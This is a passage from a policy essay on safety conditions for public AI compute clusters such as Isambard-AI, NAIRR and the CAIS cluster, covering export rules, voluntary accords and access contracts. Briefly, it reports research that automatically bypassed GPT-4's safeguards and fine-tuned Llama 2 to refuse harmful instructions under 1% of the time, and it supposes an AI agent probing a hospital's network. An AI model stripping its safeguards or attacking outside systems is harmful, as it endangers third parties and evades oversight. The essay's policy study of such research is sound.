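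The American limit equals about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips, according to a TechCrunch calculation reported in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). At the speed assumed for the tiered scheme, 750 chips would supply slightly less than 10^25 FLOP in a year, which is close to the amount at which the EU presumes systemic risk.

The rule requires exporters to ask each foreign data centre how it checks its customers, including who owns or controls them, and to keep records of the answers. If the data centre can't or won't say, the exporter has to resolve the matter before shipping anything. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) points out that suppliers may also need to look at their customers' customers, because a Chinese company might rent through an intermediary. A government would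 need this kind of flow-down duty for cloud vouchers, and the rule shows that a government can extend such checks far down a commercial supply chain, at least on paper.

Its legal basis is less certain. The bureau used to advise that export rules did not cover providing computing capacity, because the provider ships nothing to the user. It had also supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would have given it the power to control such access, but Congress hadn't passed it. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) therefore questions whether the bureau has the authority for every part of the rule.

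The rule also does not address the safety of what customers build. An exporter has to find out whether a Chinese company is behind a data centre's client, but does not have to learn anything about the client's model. A British university planning to train a model on viral data would raise no concern under the rule. The 2024 proposal was at least partly about what models might do, but it dealt with cyberattacks and would not have covered American customers.

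### Promises from the largest developers

While these rules were developing, leading American companies voluntarily agreed to some outside scrutiny. In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to admitting embedded evaluators, who are outside specialists working within the company. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same, the news agency ANI reported. Heim and colleagues' scheme is weakest when a company supplies its own chips. Embedded evaluators could help there because they don't have to rely on an outside cloud provider's records. How much they help will depend on what the companies let them see and publish.

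Later that month Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary. Each company agreed to monitor its models during training and deployment for dangerous abilities in areas such as cybersecurity and biosecurity, and to make sure that the models don't break into other systems. An internal team will check that the controls work, an independent auditor or evaluator will also assess them, and a board committee will receive the reports and make sure that the company fixes any problems.

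The accord covers most of the companies that a condition on public clusters would miss. But according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, it doesn't name a common auditor or testing method, so each company can presumably choose an evaluator and a test that suit it. The signatories do plan to meet regularly to set standards. The accord's text, reproduced in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), also says that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" later.

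The accord does very little to regulate compute providers. All four layers concern a company's own models, and none requires Google, for example, to check what its cloud customers train. Amazon and Microsoft, which run two of the largest clouds, have not signed it. The medicine team could rent from any of the three without facing the accord's audits.

### What a cluster contract can add

Supporters of conditions on public clusters can accept nearly all of this and still want the conditions, partly because funders can introduce them faster than governments can pass laws or regulations. The American identity rule took three years to get from an executive order to a formal proposal, and 14 months later it was still a proposal. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, amended it the next year and set a starting date of January 2027. A funder can change its terms with the next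 call for applications. UKRI changed its limit on requests between rounds, and it could probably add a question about hazardous biological data as quickly. A later government could drop the question just as quickly, though, while a statute is harder to undo.

A contract can also bind users whom the laws leave out. The medicine team's hours could supply at most about a seventh of the compute needed to reach the European threshold and a seventieth of that needed to reach California's. Even a much larger run might not be covered, because the European threshold applies to general-purpose models, which a narrow protein model may well not be, and the AI Act exempts models developed and used solely for scientific research. The RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in 2025, exempted accredited universities doing academic research. Britain has no comparable law, so in Bristol the access terms may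 be the only binding rules that require anyone to ask how someone could use the model to alter a virus.

The other part of the reply is that a cluster can be used to test a duty before a legislature imposes it on an industry. The i2Coalition complained that nobody had defined an adequate customer check, and commenters disagreed about whether such checks would work. An operator could run one version of a check for a year and publish how many hours it took, how many applicants gave up and how many real problems staff found. Some of these results would apply poorly to commercial providers, because a university group has few commercial secrets and gets its computing free, so it may tolerate questions that would drive a paying customer away. But the time an expert needs to review a plan for viral data is probably much the same anywhere.

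The two views are largely compatible. An operator in Bristol is a compute provider, so it could take on all four roles that Heim and colleagues describe, using records it already keeps. They also suggest that commercial providers add safety clauses to their terms of service and enforce them without waiting for a law, which is close to what a public funder would do through its access terms. If a large developer ever used a public cluster, the operator could accept the framework and incident reports that the developer already prepares under SB 53. Lennart Heim co-wrote both the 2022 proposal for tiers on a public resource and the 2024 paper on providers, and the later paper does not withdraw the earlier idea.

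The two sides disagree about small users. Heim and colleagues aim their measures at customers whose jobs cost tens of millions of dollars or more and, like Sastry and colleagues, want to spare everyone else the burden. A supporter of cluster conditions thinks a $2 million project like the medicine team's already deserves review, because the danger of a model trained on viral data has little to do with its cost.

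A government with only a few specialists in biological weapons may also have to choose between having them check the largest developers' tests and having them read applications in Bristol. Checking the tests is a much better use of their time if the worry is about the most capable general models. Reading applications takes less time, since each round has at most eleven top-tier projects, and it addresses a risk that no developer law in the table reliably covers. However, a team with $2 million could still rent computing power from a commercial cloud. To prevent this, the government could require commercial cloud providers to ask the same question about viral data, and the team would then gain much less by leaving Bristol.

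## The case for open access and for spending public compute on safety research

If every compute provider had to ask its customers about viral data, many more people would answer safety questions, most of them with nothing dangerous in mind. Supporters of open access want to ask as little as possible of people who use public clusters. They argue that governments build these clusters so that more people can do AI research, and that duties on users would fall on university groups and small firms while the largest developers kept using their own chips. They would rather reduce risk by giving a good share of public compute to AI safety research.

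### Who wants open access

The NAIRR pilot made its first awards, to 35 projects, in May 2024. Axios' *NSF DOE announce first AI research resource awards* (2024) described the resource as a way for people outside the technology giants to use powerful AI. Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and datasets, told Axios that wider access also depends on sharing knowledge. The open-source groups EleutherAI, Databricks and AI2 were also pressing for openness in NAIRR. The Mozilla Foundation goes further, saying in a passage that Davies and Vipra quote that public AI "should create open, accessible public goods and shared resources".

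The people who run research computers make a similar case. The San Diego Supercomputer Center will run NAIRR's new operations centre under a $35 million, five-year award. Its director, Frank Würthwein, hopes that wider access will enable "ambitious ideas and discoveries that might otherwise remain out of reach" (Bruch, 2026, *Strengthening America’s AI Ecosystem with the Launch of the NSF NAIRR Operations Center*). The US National Science Foundation (NSF), which leads NAIRR, also wants it to contribute to American leadership in science and technology.

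Britain's government has a more commercial aim. *Investment beyond the cash* (2026), a pitch to start-ups by the state investor Sovereign AI, calls compute "a core constraint on frontier AI" and argues that it affects where teams choose to locate. Sovereign AI says founders asked for this kind of help, but that is a government's account of what they want.

None of these statements is an argument against safety conditions. The Public AI Network, another group that Davies and Vipra quote, wants universal access to some AI capabilities but also wants the public to keep ultimate control over AI development. Mozilla wants public AI to take on work whose ethical or security problems make it "irresponsible to pursue via private development". By that standard, the medicine team belongs on a public cluster partly because its model could be dangerous, and staff in Bristol would have to supervise it.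 A case against conditions based on open access would also have to show that the conditions would keep out useful research or do some other serious harm.

### What a duty costs a small project

Many safety duties cost about the same whatever the size of the project, so they burden small projects most. Suppose an outside test of a model costs $10,000 (an invented figure; a specialist virology test could cost far more). At $2 per GPU-hour, the test would cost ten times as much as the computing time for the lecturer's class, a quarter as much as the small firm's, and 0.5% as much as the medicine team's. An award of GPU-hours also doesn't give a university group cash to pay a tester. A large developer can keep testers on staff and spread the expense over many models.

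NAIRR's users already do some paperwork. For its first call, the NAIRR pilot asked for a proposal of up to three pages, short updates after one and three months, and a three-page final report. Applicants also had to list the citizenship of everyone who needed an account, because some of the machines were at restricted federal facilities. Even with these requirements, reviewers rated 50 projects positively and the pilot had resources for only 35, according to FedScoop's *NSF, Energy announce first 35 projects to access National AI Research Resource*. But these figures leave out anyone who gave up before applying, and most researchers would find three pages about their own work easier to write than a risk assessment.

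Delay may matter more than money. The pilot expected projects to finish within six months, so a safety review that took one of those months would leave five for the research. Many machine-learning researchers plan their work around three large conferences, whose submission deadlines are roughly four months apart. A group that gets its GPU-hours six weeks late could miss one deadline and have to wait about four months for the next.

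Some of this delay is avoidable, because a specialist can read the safety section of a proposal while other reviewers score the science. The pilot made its first awards a little over three months after its launch in January 2024, which was ample time to read a page about viral data. Testing after training is harder to fit in because it can't start until the model exists.

### Who chooses the research

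University researchers expect to choose their own questions and publish what they find. A safety condition could give officials a say in both. The NAIRR pilot told applicants that "all project results must be open and publishable". Under that rule, an American version of the medicine team would face the conflict between publication and safety. If the team withheld its model, other scientists would have a harder time checking its results.

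Officials could also use the word "safety" for whatever the current government cares about. The pilot began under President Biden's executive order on safe, secure and trustworthy AI, and its first call favoured research on those topics. One aim was to assure that models align "with societal values", which leaves a great deal to the reviewer's judgement. Under President Trump, NSF presented the planned operations centre as support for the White House's AI Action Plan. Bruch reports that Ashley Atkins, the centre's deputy director, has also linked it to the Genesis Mission, the administration's programme for scientific discovery with AI. Interpretability, security and trust are still among NAIRR's goals after the change of president, though they are less prominent than in the first call.

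The worry about official discretion applies at least as much when a funder reduces risk by choosing what to support. A funder who reserves GPU-hours for safety research is choosing topics, whereas a rule about testing can leave a team free to pick its own. Someone who distrusts officials' judgement might reasonably prefer a narrow written condition, such as a test for any model trained on viruses that infect humans, to a broad research priority.

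### Competition between countries

Sovereign AI offers start-ups time on Isambard-AI and on Dawn, a second national machine in Cambridge. It expects capacity to grow twentyfold by 2030 from more than 5,500 chips, which would mean at least 110,000, and plans to add £250 million of cloud credits. It will also pay for a company's first ten visas for researchers, each granted within one working day. A government offering visas that quickly is unlikely to welcome a safety review that takes months. American officials also link public compute to national competition. When the cloud company Voltage Park gave NAIRR a million GPU-hours on Nvidia's H100 chips, NSF described the pilot as a way to drive innovation and "national competitiveness".

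One objection is that if Britain required safety tests and another country didn't, founders would move and Britain would lose their companies without making anyone safer. This is a fair concern about start-ups, which can move and often need to work quickly. It is much less convincing for university groups, because few professors would move a laboratory abroad to avoid a risk assessment. Even a founder would have to weigh the extra work against free compute, fast visas and the chance of a government contract.

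Sovereign AI claims, on a page meant to attract founders, that compute influences where start-ups locate. That may well be right, but a few questions about biological data wouldn't necessarily drive founders away. Davies and Vipra see a tension between national competitiveness and a wider range of public-interest uses, but say such uses might also make a country more competitive.

### Giving priority to safety research

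With more good projects than it could support, the NAIRR pilot had to choose, and its first call put safety research first. Besides alignment with societal values, it listed these aims:

- testing and validating AI systems;
- making models more accurate and reliable while controlling bias;
- improving privacy and making models easier to interpret;
- making models harder to attack.

Projects in fields such as health care and the environment had second priority, but the 35 winners still included work on aquatic science and agricultural pests as well as on language-model safety.

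Some of the projects have published results. According to NSF's *NAIRR at 2 years*, one team found a security risk in which attackers target AI systems themselves rather than the software those systems produce. NSF's *U.S. NAIRR pilot brings cutting-edge AI resources to researchers and educators* describes a project to test whether language models remain trustworthy after they are compressed to make them smaller and cheaper to run. Both subjects are useful, but two examples are not much evidence for judging the programme.

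Research grants give a rough idea of how much compute safety research might get without a special effort. The Federation of American Scientists' *Trust Issues* examined a random sample of grants that NSF's computing directorate made between 2018 and 2022. It estimated that 10–15% of the directorate's annual AI funding supported trustworthy AI, a category that includes fairness and privacy as well as robustness and interpretability. The same share of UKRI's 8 million GPU-hours would be 800,000 to 1.2 million, about as much as the medicine team wants for one model.

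A government can also reserve compute for its own evaluators. When the first 168 chips of Isambard-AI went into service in May 2024, the minister for AI, Jonathan Berry, named Britain's AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute), which tests advanced models, among the organisations that would benefit. His statement, as quoted in Computer Weekly's *Bristol goes live with UK AI supercomputer*, did not promise the institute a fixed number of GPU-hours. Running all year, those first chips could supply about 1.5 million GPU-hours between all users, and the full machine can supply about 48 million. A guaranteed share would help evaluators, because a test of a new model is much less useful if it waits in the queue until after the model's release.

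### The Center for AI Safety's cluster

The clearest example of a cluster dedicated to safety is a private one, offered by the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), an American non-profit. Researchers can use its 256 Nvidia A100 chips free of charge, according to CAIS's *Compute Cluster*. These chips can supply at most 2.2 million GPU-hours a year. An A100 is slower than Isambard-AI's chips, with a peak of about 312 trillion operations per second for 16-bit numbers. At 40% utilisation, the cluster would deliver about 10^24 FLOP a year, less than the 1.4 × 10^24 that the medicine team could use in one project. A government could match the cluster with a small fraction of Isambard-AI's capacity.

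To get access, the head of a research group submits a project to CAIS for approval. They can add up to four collaborators, or more with permission. CAIS sets no limit on a full project's GPU-hours, but the scheduler gives large jobs lower priority, and a job can run for more than 48 hours only if staff agree. Staff review progress in February, June and October, after the main conference deadlines. A group must send an update for each review to keep its access, and it can request at most two review periods before applying for an extension.

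CAIS also suspends users who work on anything outside the approved research, and it excludes projects that improve a model's "general capabilities", such as its reasoning on typical problems, even if the model would become safer as a result. These conditions are stricter than anything Heim and Anderljung proposed for small users of a public resource. By 2025 CAIS was accepting new outside applications only from researchers with AI safety grants from Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic funder. The same rules on a national cluster would exclude the lecturer's class, the small firm and probably the medicine team, so a government that wanted open access could apply them to only part of its machine.

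One group of researchers used the cluster to automatically bypass the safeguards of GPT-4 and other AI systems. Another spent a few hundred dollars on further training that cut the refusal rate of Meta's Llama 2 on harmful instructions to below 1%. A third built a lie detector for language models that asks a fixed set of unrelated questions after a suspected lie. CAIS chose these examples for its website, and some of the papers might have appeared even without its chips.

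Attackers could use the first two results as easily as defenders could. A public programme for safety research might therefore need its own rules on what to publish and when. The Llama 2 result is also a real example of the cheap, harmful adaptation that compute-based tiers would place in the lowest tier.

### Letting outsiders examine existing models

Safety researchers need models to study as well as chips. Heim and Anderljung wanted NAIRR's API to offer existing models from companies and government agencies as well as those trained on the resource. They expected companies to become less willing to let people download their best models. Outsiders could use the API to look for security flaws and biases, and could spend their NAIRR allocations on these queries even if another organisation hosted the model. Such audits can be very cheap, and Heim and Anderljung calculated that the 10,000 prompts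 and answers for a study of bias in GPT-3 would have cost about $24 at OpenAI's prices. Use of the API would be monitored for signs of misuse, such as requests for large amounts of political content.

They expected it to be much harder to persuade companies to take part. A company might join because outsiders would find faults in its models, or because customers would trust its claims more after an independent check. NAIRR could also pay companies and keep their models secure. It could expect teams that trained models on its own machines to make those models available, and the government could require access to some of its own high-stakes systems. But the proposal would not oblige private developers to join.

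NSF has since funded something close to this. A $9 million grant to Northeastern University supports the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), which runs large models for researchers and lets them see the internal calculations. Researchers use a programming tool called NNsight to specify which calculations to record or change, and NDIF runs the experiment on its own machines, where many users share the same chips and models. Researchers can alter how a model runs "without taking custody of the underlying model", as *NDIF resilient ecosystem* puts it. This lets an auditor investigate how a model produces an answer, which a chat window does not show.

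This access has a large gap. *NNsight and NDIF*, a paper by Byron Wallace, David Bau and others, covers open-weight models, which people can already download. NDIF saves researchers money and engineering work on these models, but it can't keep the models from anyone who wants to misuse them. Outsiders need help more with closed models than with open ones, but their access to closed models still depends on the developer's consent. The embedded evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI promised in September 2026 also depend on that consent.

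### Whether safety research can replace conditions

Safety research could reduce risk far beyond the cluster where it took place. If a group in Bristol found a cheap way to test whether a model helps with virus design, developers everywhere could use it, including companies that would never apply for public compute. A condition in the medicine team's contract, by contrast, covers only that team. Developing the test would probably be a better use of a specialist's time than reading a thousand harmless applications.

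But safety research does not cancel the risk from another project on the same machine. Its benefits are uncertain, may come years later, and may concern a different danger. A lie detector for chatbots, for example, won't make the medicine team's model any safer. And when there isn't enough compute to go round, every GPU-hour that a funder reserves for safety is one that another good project can't use.

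Supporters of conditions also have a good answer to the objection about small projects. The light duties in Heim and Anderljung's bottom tier start with a description of the project, which NAIRR's applicants already write, so the extra work might be a single paragraph. Reading it wouldn't take long either. By Bruch's count, the pilot served about 900 research teams and educators in two and a half years, or roughly 360 a year. A biologist who spent 15 minutes on each successful application would need 90 hours a year. The new operations centre will receive an average of $7 million a year, so it could probably afford that, even if the biologist also read a few hundred unsuccessful applications.

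Light duties don't solve the problem for medium-sized projects. If staff asked a small firm for an outside test, the firm might have to spend a quarter of the value of its allocation on it. A funder could pay for the test, but the firm would still have to wait for the result. The complaint that the largest developers escape safety duties is weaker than it was in 2022, because the EU and California now place heavier duties on them than anyone proposes for a class or a small firm.

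Heim and Anderljung combine the two approaches in their comment, which recommends tiered access to compute and better access for auditors. UKRI could likewise award GPU-hours to a group to develop a test for dangerous virology models. But the medicine team could still publish its model without taking the test, unless its contract required the test.

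## What access terms require of users today

If the medicine team won its hours in Bristol today, the University of Bristol's published *Access Terms*, as they stood in April 2026, would not require it to test its model for dangerous abilities. The university could question the team, share project details with the government and cut off the team's access. But most of these powers exist to protect the machine, its other users and the university. It is less clear whether the university could use them against a model that endangered only people elsewhere.

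### The contract for Isambard-AI

A user accepts the terms by clicking a button or by starting to use the machine. The contract is between the University of Bristol and the user's employer, so a researcher who clicks the button is promising that she has authority to bind her employer. The employer has to cover the cost if an outsider brings a claim against Bristol over what she did, while Bristol caps its own liability at £1,000 in most cases. This gives the employer a reason to check what its researchers train, though probably a weak one, because a victim would find it very hard to trace a modified virus back to one published model.

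Users may run only the project they described when they applied. This may be the most useful clause for safety, because it makes the application binding. If the medicine team wrote that it would leave out viruses that infect humans and then included them, Bristol could suspend it. But if the team proposed to include them and still received its GPU hours, it would be keeping to the contract. The clause's usefulness therefore depends on what the application form asks.

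Users must also obey the EU's AI Act and "any UK laws directed to artificial intelligence" where these apply, along with any guidance issued under them. These rules currently require very little of the medicine team, because the EU's Act exempts models made solely for scientific research and Britain has no comparable law. The university promises to try to supply information about the machine that helps users comply, but accepts no responsibility if they don't.

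A broader clause in the Isambard-AI terms requires users to "run any artificial intelligence in accordance with any governmental guidance, regulations and/or law". Government guidance does not normally bind people the way law does. Under this clause, if a ministry published two pages on training models with viral sequences, those pages would in effect become part of every Isambard-AI user's contract, without a vote in Parliament. The guidance would have to be fairly precise, though, or Bristol could never show that a user had ignored it.

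Bristol can ask for information about a user's "Material" only to check that the user is following the terms. Material means the software and data that users bring to the machine and the results they compute there, so it seems to include a trained model. Bristol could ask the medicine team what was in its training data and probably what its own tests had shown, and could share the answers with UKRI or with any public authority that required them. But none of the terms limits what a model may be able to do, so Bristol would struggle to justify demanding a new virology test.

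Users vouch for their answers in any due diligence assessment of themselves or their project. They may transfer data only to or from places that the assessment lists and that Bristol or UKRI has approved. These rules appear under the heading "Artificial Intelligence and National Security", alongside export controls and checks on foreign partners. A rule for containing a dangerous model might look much the same, because it would also need to limit where the weights could go. However, the existing transfer rule would not stop anyone from copying the weights once they had reached an approved server at the team's own university.

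Export controls also apply to a project's output, and users are "wholly responsible" for complying with them. British and American export law restricts the sharing of some technology that could help make weapons, which could conceivably include a biological model. The medicine team would have to work out for itself whether its model is covered.

### When Bristol can stop a project

Bristol can suspend a user's access as soon as it seems to the university or UKRI that the user is breaking the terms. To close an account, it must reasonably determine that the user has committed a material breach, might harm the machine or other users' work, or poses a security risk to the machine "or any third party". It can also halt a program without any breach, but only where necessary to protect its legitimate interests, the machine, or other users' work or data.

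These powers would work well against some AI dangers. If a project on the cluster were testing an AI agent that started probing a hospital's network, the agent would plainly be a security risk to a third party, and users have promised not to send malicious software. Bristol could halt the program as soon as anyone noticed and argue about the breach afterwards.

Suppose the medicine team has used two-thirds of its hours when it discovers that its model suggests changes that would make a virus more harmful. The team is running the project it described, has broken no law, and poses no danger to the machine. To halt the work, Bristol might have to argue that its reputation is a legitimate interest and that a scandal would hurt it. This argument has some support, because the terms allow the university to sue over damage to its reputation, and the Bristol Centre for Supercomputing's *Acceptable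 Use Policy* forbids any use that brings the university into disrepute. Bristol could also read "security risk" to cover biological security as well as computer security. A university lawyer would probably accept one of these arguments in an emergency, but an operator shouldn't have to rely on a clause about its reputation to stop work on a dangerous model.

Bristol might never hear that a model has turned out to be dangerous. Users have to report leaked passwords, a compromised system and suspected breaches of the software licences, but they have no duty to report a dangerous model.

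The contract is weakest when the team is ready to release its model. Users of Isambard-AI agree to "disseminate the useful results acquired from all research", and another clause requires them to make all results freely available "for wider societal benefit". Neither clause has an exception for a model that failed a safety test, so the default is to publish. The medicine team could argue that a hazardous model is not a useful result and that publishing it would benefit nobody, and Bristol would be unlikely to sue a team for being careful. But a less careful team could publish the same model and comply fully, because the terms don't require any test of a model's abilities, outside audit or review before release.

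### Approval by subject

The acceptable-use policy already requires prior approval for research on certain subjects. A researcher who wants to store or study extremist material must first get written permission from a research ethics committee. The university's information security staff, the director of the computing centre and the University Secretary's Office must then be told. Someone with a genuine academic need for obscene material must ask the university's chief digital and information officer. Research that involves mining cryptocurrency needs the director's approval.

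The policy has no similar rule for someone who wants to train a model on the genomes of dangerous viruses. The Bristol Centre for Supercomputing cites a legal duty under the Counter-Terrorism and Security Act 2015 to help prevent people from being drawn into terrorism. Universities have no matching duty for AI models, which is one reason for the difference. But the procedure would be easy to copy. It applies to a single folder of propaganda as much as to a large archive, so a version for viral data would also cover the small projects that a compute threshold misses.

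Such a rule relies on researchers to come forward. Most probably would, because staying silent would risk their access just to avoid a form. For minor breaches, the centre may inform the lead researcher or the funder. For more serious ones, users can expect to be suspended during an investigation and may lose access permanently. The expertise of ethics committees is a harder problem, because they mostly know about consent, privacy and harm to the people being studied. To assess the medicine team's model, a committee would need a virologist and perhaps someone who tests AI systems.

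### What the funder adds

UKRI funds Isambard-AI through a grant, and the University of Bristol's *Schedule 1* includes an excerpt of the grant's terms. Users must not do anything that would put Bristol in breach of those terms. In the excerpt, UKRI and Bristol acknowledge that running AI supercomputers is "an emerging area with a number of ethical and legal challenges" and that further regulation may follow. They accept joint responsibility for identifying ethical issues "relating to the Project" and for getting any approval needed before the work starts.

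The ethics clause requires Bristol and UKRI to consider the ethics of the "Project", which is defined as buying the cluster, running it and managing users' access. The definition expressly excludes users' own research, so the clause does not require them to consider what a particular user is building. Another clause, on health and safety at work, allows UKRI to demand a "safety risk assessment" and audit the results.

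According to the University of Bristol's *Schedule 4*, the grant supports "research that informs frontier risk mitigation, particularly AI safety", as well as research by universities, non-profit organisations and public bodies. Users must make every reasonable effort to ensure that what they learn is used in line with this description. An argument that a careless release contradicts the aim of reducing risk would be weak, because almost any academic project fits the rest of the description.

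UKRI has more influence when it chooses projects. In the UK government's *Sovereign AI AIRR launch opportunity* (2025), an early call for academic teams, a panel of AI researchers judged proposals on their fit with the priorities, their ambition and the team's experience with GPUs. The priorities included biosciences and defence, but none of the criteria concerned ethics or safety. UKRI later asked applicants on its Innovator route, for awards of up to 150,000 GPU-hours, to show that they had "identified and evaluated" ethical or responsible research issues and could manage them. The *AI open access call* of 2026 then used much the same three criteria as the launch call and added one on ethical or responsible research.

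That is progress, but the medicine team could still get through review fairly easily. Its reviewers would be other applicants, who might work on fusion or quantum computing and know nothing about viruses. The open access call sets no separate pass mark for ethics, so excellent science could presumably make up for a thin ethics answer. UKRI can later pause a project for urgent national needs, but this would do little to stop a dangerous training run, because UKRI promises to reschedule whatever it interrupts.

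Small firms on the Rapid Access route face no ethics criterion. According to UKRI's *Isambard-AI and Zenith AIRR supercomputers* (2026), a staff member checks whether the project is in scope, whether the hours would help and whether anyone has raised concerns about the firm's compliance information. UKRI aims to give firms access within two weeks of applying, whereas in November 2025 it allowed up to two months. A firm that has used over 90% of its 20,000 GPU-hours can ask for 50% more, and the top-up policy mentions a new subsidy check but no new risk check.

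So the small firm with the patients' notes could reach 30,000 GPU-hours without giving a scored answer about what happens if its system leaves out an allergy. The tiered scheme described earlier would have required a written risk assessment at 7,000. UKRI has good reasons to be quick with start-ups, but one question about harm would take up little of the two weeks.

The UK government also offers small firms time on commercial clouds. Its *Cloud access call* (2026) planned about 20 awards of up to £400,000 each. At $1.30 to the pound and $2 per GPU-hour, the maximum award would buy about 260,000 GPU-hours, thirteen times the basic Rapid Access award. Assessors consider whether a team can "deliver the project safely", but only as part of judging whether the project is mature enough to succeed. Users must also follow the "system operating procedures" or face "civil and criminal liabilities up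 to and including imprisonment". The call puts this requirement under "Security" and leaves further details for successful applicants, so the procedures more likely concern the protection of computer systems than the behaviour of models.

Projects that win time on Isambard-AI also receive award terms from UKRI with their offer letter. These terms, which the call pages don't reproduce, could contain safety duties that the university's own documents lack. Any such duties would influence applicants more if the funder printed them in the call, while teams are still deciding what to propose.

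### Start-ups and the ban on commercial use

Bristol's terms require users "to not use the System for any commercial use", and the grant also bans this. Yet the University of Bristol's *Isambard-AI supercomputer powers £500m UK Sovereign AI fund* announces that companies backed by the fund can get up to a million GPU-hours on the machine. The Rapid Access route is also meant for firms developing products before launch.

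These can be reconciled by reading "commercial use" narrowly, so that it covers selling a service that runs on the cluster but not the research behind a product. The grant partly supports this reading, because it defines research to include experimental development. But users of Isambard-AI also promise that their research "will not be undertaken for private or commercial consumption or gain". It is hard to see how a start-up could keep that promise, since its investors, including the state, hope for a gain. Computer Weekly's *UK’s Sovereign AI supports supercomputing and drug discovery AI startups* reports that some of the first companies to receive compute gave the fund a right of first refusal on investment.

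It seems likelier that the start-ups have a separate contract. The access terms let Bristol agree in writing to host projects that have no UKRI grant, but the ban on commercial use has no such exception. Isambard-AI's *Apply via time awarded by Sovereign AI* refers applicants to another page for the criteria. Sovereign AI's *Offer Beyond Investment* tells companies to expect due diligence and to comply with all applicable laws, including copyright law, but it doesn't include a contract. None of these documents shows which terms the start-ups accept.

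The gap matters because these projects can be large, and some are in biology. The first six recipients, in April 2026, worked in fields including biological foundation models and engineering biology. By June, more than 200 applicants had requested over 67 million GPU-hours, according to Sovereign AI's *We're DOUBLING Compute Access for the UK's Most Ambitious AI Startups* (2026). That is more than Isambard-AI can supply in a year. Some applicants wanted to build frontier models.

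Sovereign AI judges applicants on strategic relevance to Britain, plans for growth, technical quality and need for compute. Its focus areas include "dual-use systems", meaning technology with both civilian and military uses, but none of the four criteria is about safety. If the medicine team formed a company, it could request a similar number of hours on the same machine through either the open access call, where reviewers would score its answer on ethics, or Sovereign AI, where they would not. The due diligence might include a question about misuse, and would be a sensible place for one.

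Members of the House of Lords have also pressed the government on copyright. In April 2026, one member asked what terms, monitoring and audits prevent people from using the AI Research Resource to train models that infringe copyright. The minister, Baroness Lloyd of Effra, replied that "binding contractual and operational conditions" govern access, according to Parallel Parliament's copy of the parliamentary record, *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). When asked whether companies must show that they had lawful access to the works they train on, she referred to due diligence and to the expectation that companies obey the law (Parallel Parliament, *Sovereign AI Fund*, 2026).

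The government is thus willing to use access terms to influence what people train on a public machine. It could make the same argument for viral data. But expecting companies to obey the law is a much weaker condition than requiring evidence, and hardly any law covers dangerous models.

### American terms

ACCESS, an American programme, gives researchers time on computers at many sites. Its *Acceptable Use Policy* (2025) gives broader power to stop a user than Bristol's terms do. The organisations that grant access, the sites that own the computers and the project's lead researcher can all "regulate, suspend or terminate your access", and the policy lists no grounds they must establish first. A site hosting the medicine team could suspend it over a worrying test result and would not have to argue about the site's reputation.

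Many of the other conditions resemble Bristol's. Users may do only the work they described in their request and may not use the computers for financial gain. They must report security breaches at once. The lead researcher vets everyone who joins the project and makes sure that no federal research-security ban applies to them. ACCESS awards time for "open research intended for publication", so an American medicine team would again be expected to publish by default.

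The policy mentions AI only once, to stop people from uploading allocation proposals to unapproved generative AI tools. It doesn't mention the risks of models that users build. Individual sites have their own policies, which users must also follow, so a university or laboratory could add a safety duty for its own machine. A duty in the common policy would cover more users, and ACCESS could introduce one easily because every user must accept the policy again every 12 months.

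In its first call, the NAIRR pilot asked for short proposals, progress updates and open results. The US Senate's *CREATE AI Act* (2026), introduced by Senator Young and three colleagues, would make the resource permanent and leave safety conditions to officials' discretion. NSF would have to establish the resource within a year of enactment. The bill sets out who may use the resource, excludes anyone employed by or acting for certain foreign countries, and requires the managers to appoint a contact for research security. The managers could charge fees but would have to keep a free tier.

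The Senate's text lacks the safety requirements of the NAIRR Task Force's draft bill, and has no clause on safety testing, ethics review or the release of models. Under the Senate's text, managers must encourage users to make their software open source. It is unclear whether this includes models, because another clause lists "software" and "models" separately. NSF could put a question about dangerous models on the application form, since the bill leaves the application process to the managers. But a university could object that Congress had specified research security in some detail and had not mentioned model safety.

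### Europe, India and China

In November 2024, Davies and Vipra summarised the access conditions of other large programmes. They list "development practices and safety requirements" among the common types of condition, but none of the entries in their country-by-country table is a safety test.

The EU's EuroHPC programme is free for research projects. It reserves half of its computing time for researchers based in the EU, and member states decide who gets the rest. This split would complicate any safety condition, because a rule that EU officials set for their half might not apply to the time that national governments allocate. France also buys supercomputers through its national computing body, GENCI, and favours projects that serve national interests and strategic sectors.

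India's main tool is a subsidy of about $600 million for the purchase of GPUs, with a ban on resale. Without the ban, a safety check on the first user would do little, because that user could resell the subsidised compute to someone the government never approved.

Chinese cities offer vouchers that cover 40–50% of a start-up's computing costs. Conditions vary locally and often depend on where the company is. China's registration requirement for large language models may apply wherever developers train them. If so, it is more like a law on developers than a condition of using a public cluster.

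| Programme | On application | During the run | Before release | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isambard-AI, open access call (UK) | Ethics criterion; partner checks | Run only the described project; supply information on request; follow AI law and guidance | Export controls; no model test, audit or release review | Share useful results |
| Rapid Access (UK) | Check for compliance concerns | On Isambard-AI, the same access terms | As above | As above |
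| Sovereign AI (UK) | Due diligence; four criteria, none on safety | Obey all applicable laws | – | – |
| Cloud credits (UK) | Ability to deliver "safely" | Follow system operating procedures | – | Surveys and interviews |
| ACCESS (US) | Lead researcher vets users | Run only the approved work; report security breaches | None in the common policy | Publish openly |
| NAIRR pilot, first call (US) | Short proposal; citizenship of account holders | Updates after one and three months | – | Final report; open results |
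| EuroHPC (EU) | Organisation in a participating state | – | – | Publish research |
| GENCI (France) | Fit with national interests | – | – | – |
| GPU subsidies (India) | – | No resale | – | – |
| City vouchers (China) | Location of the company | – | Registration of large language models (timing not stated) | – |

A dash means that the source for that row, whether a call, web page or summary, names no condition for that stage, though the full contract may. The entries for the EU, France, India and China come from Davies and Vipra's summary, which is two years old and gives each only a few phrases. The rows for Isambard-AI and ACCESS are more reliable because they are based on the terms that users accept.

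### Whether operators use their powers for safety

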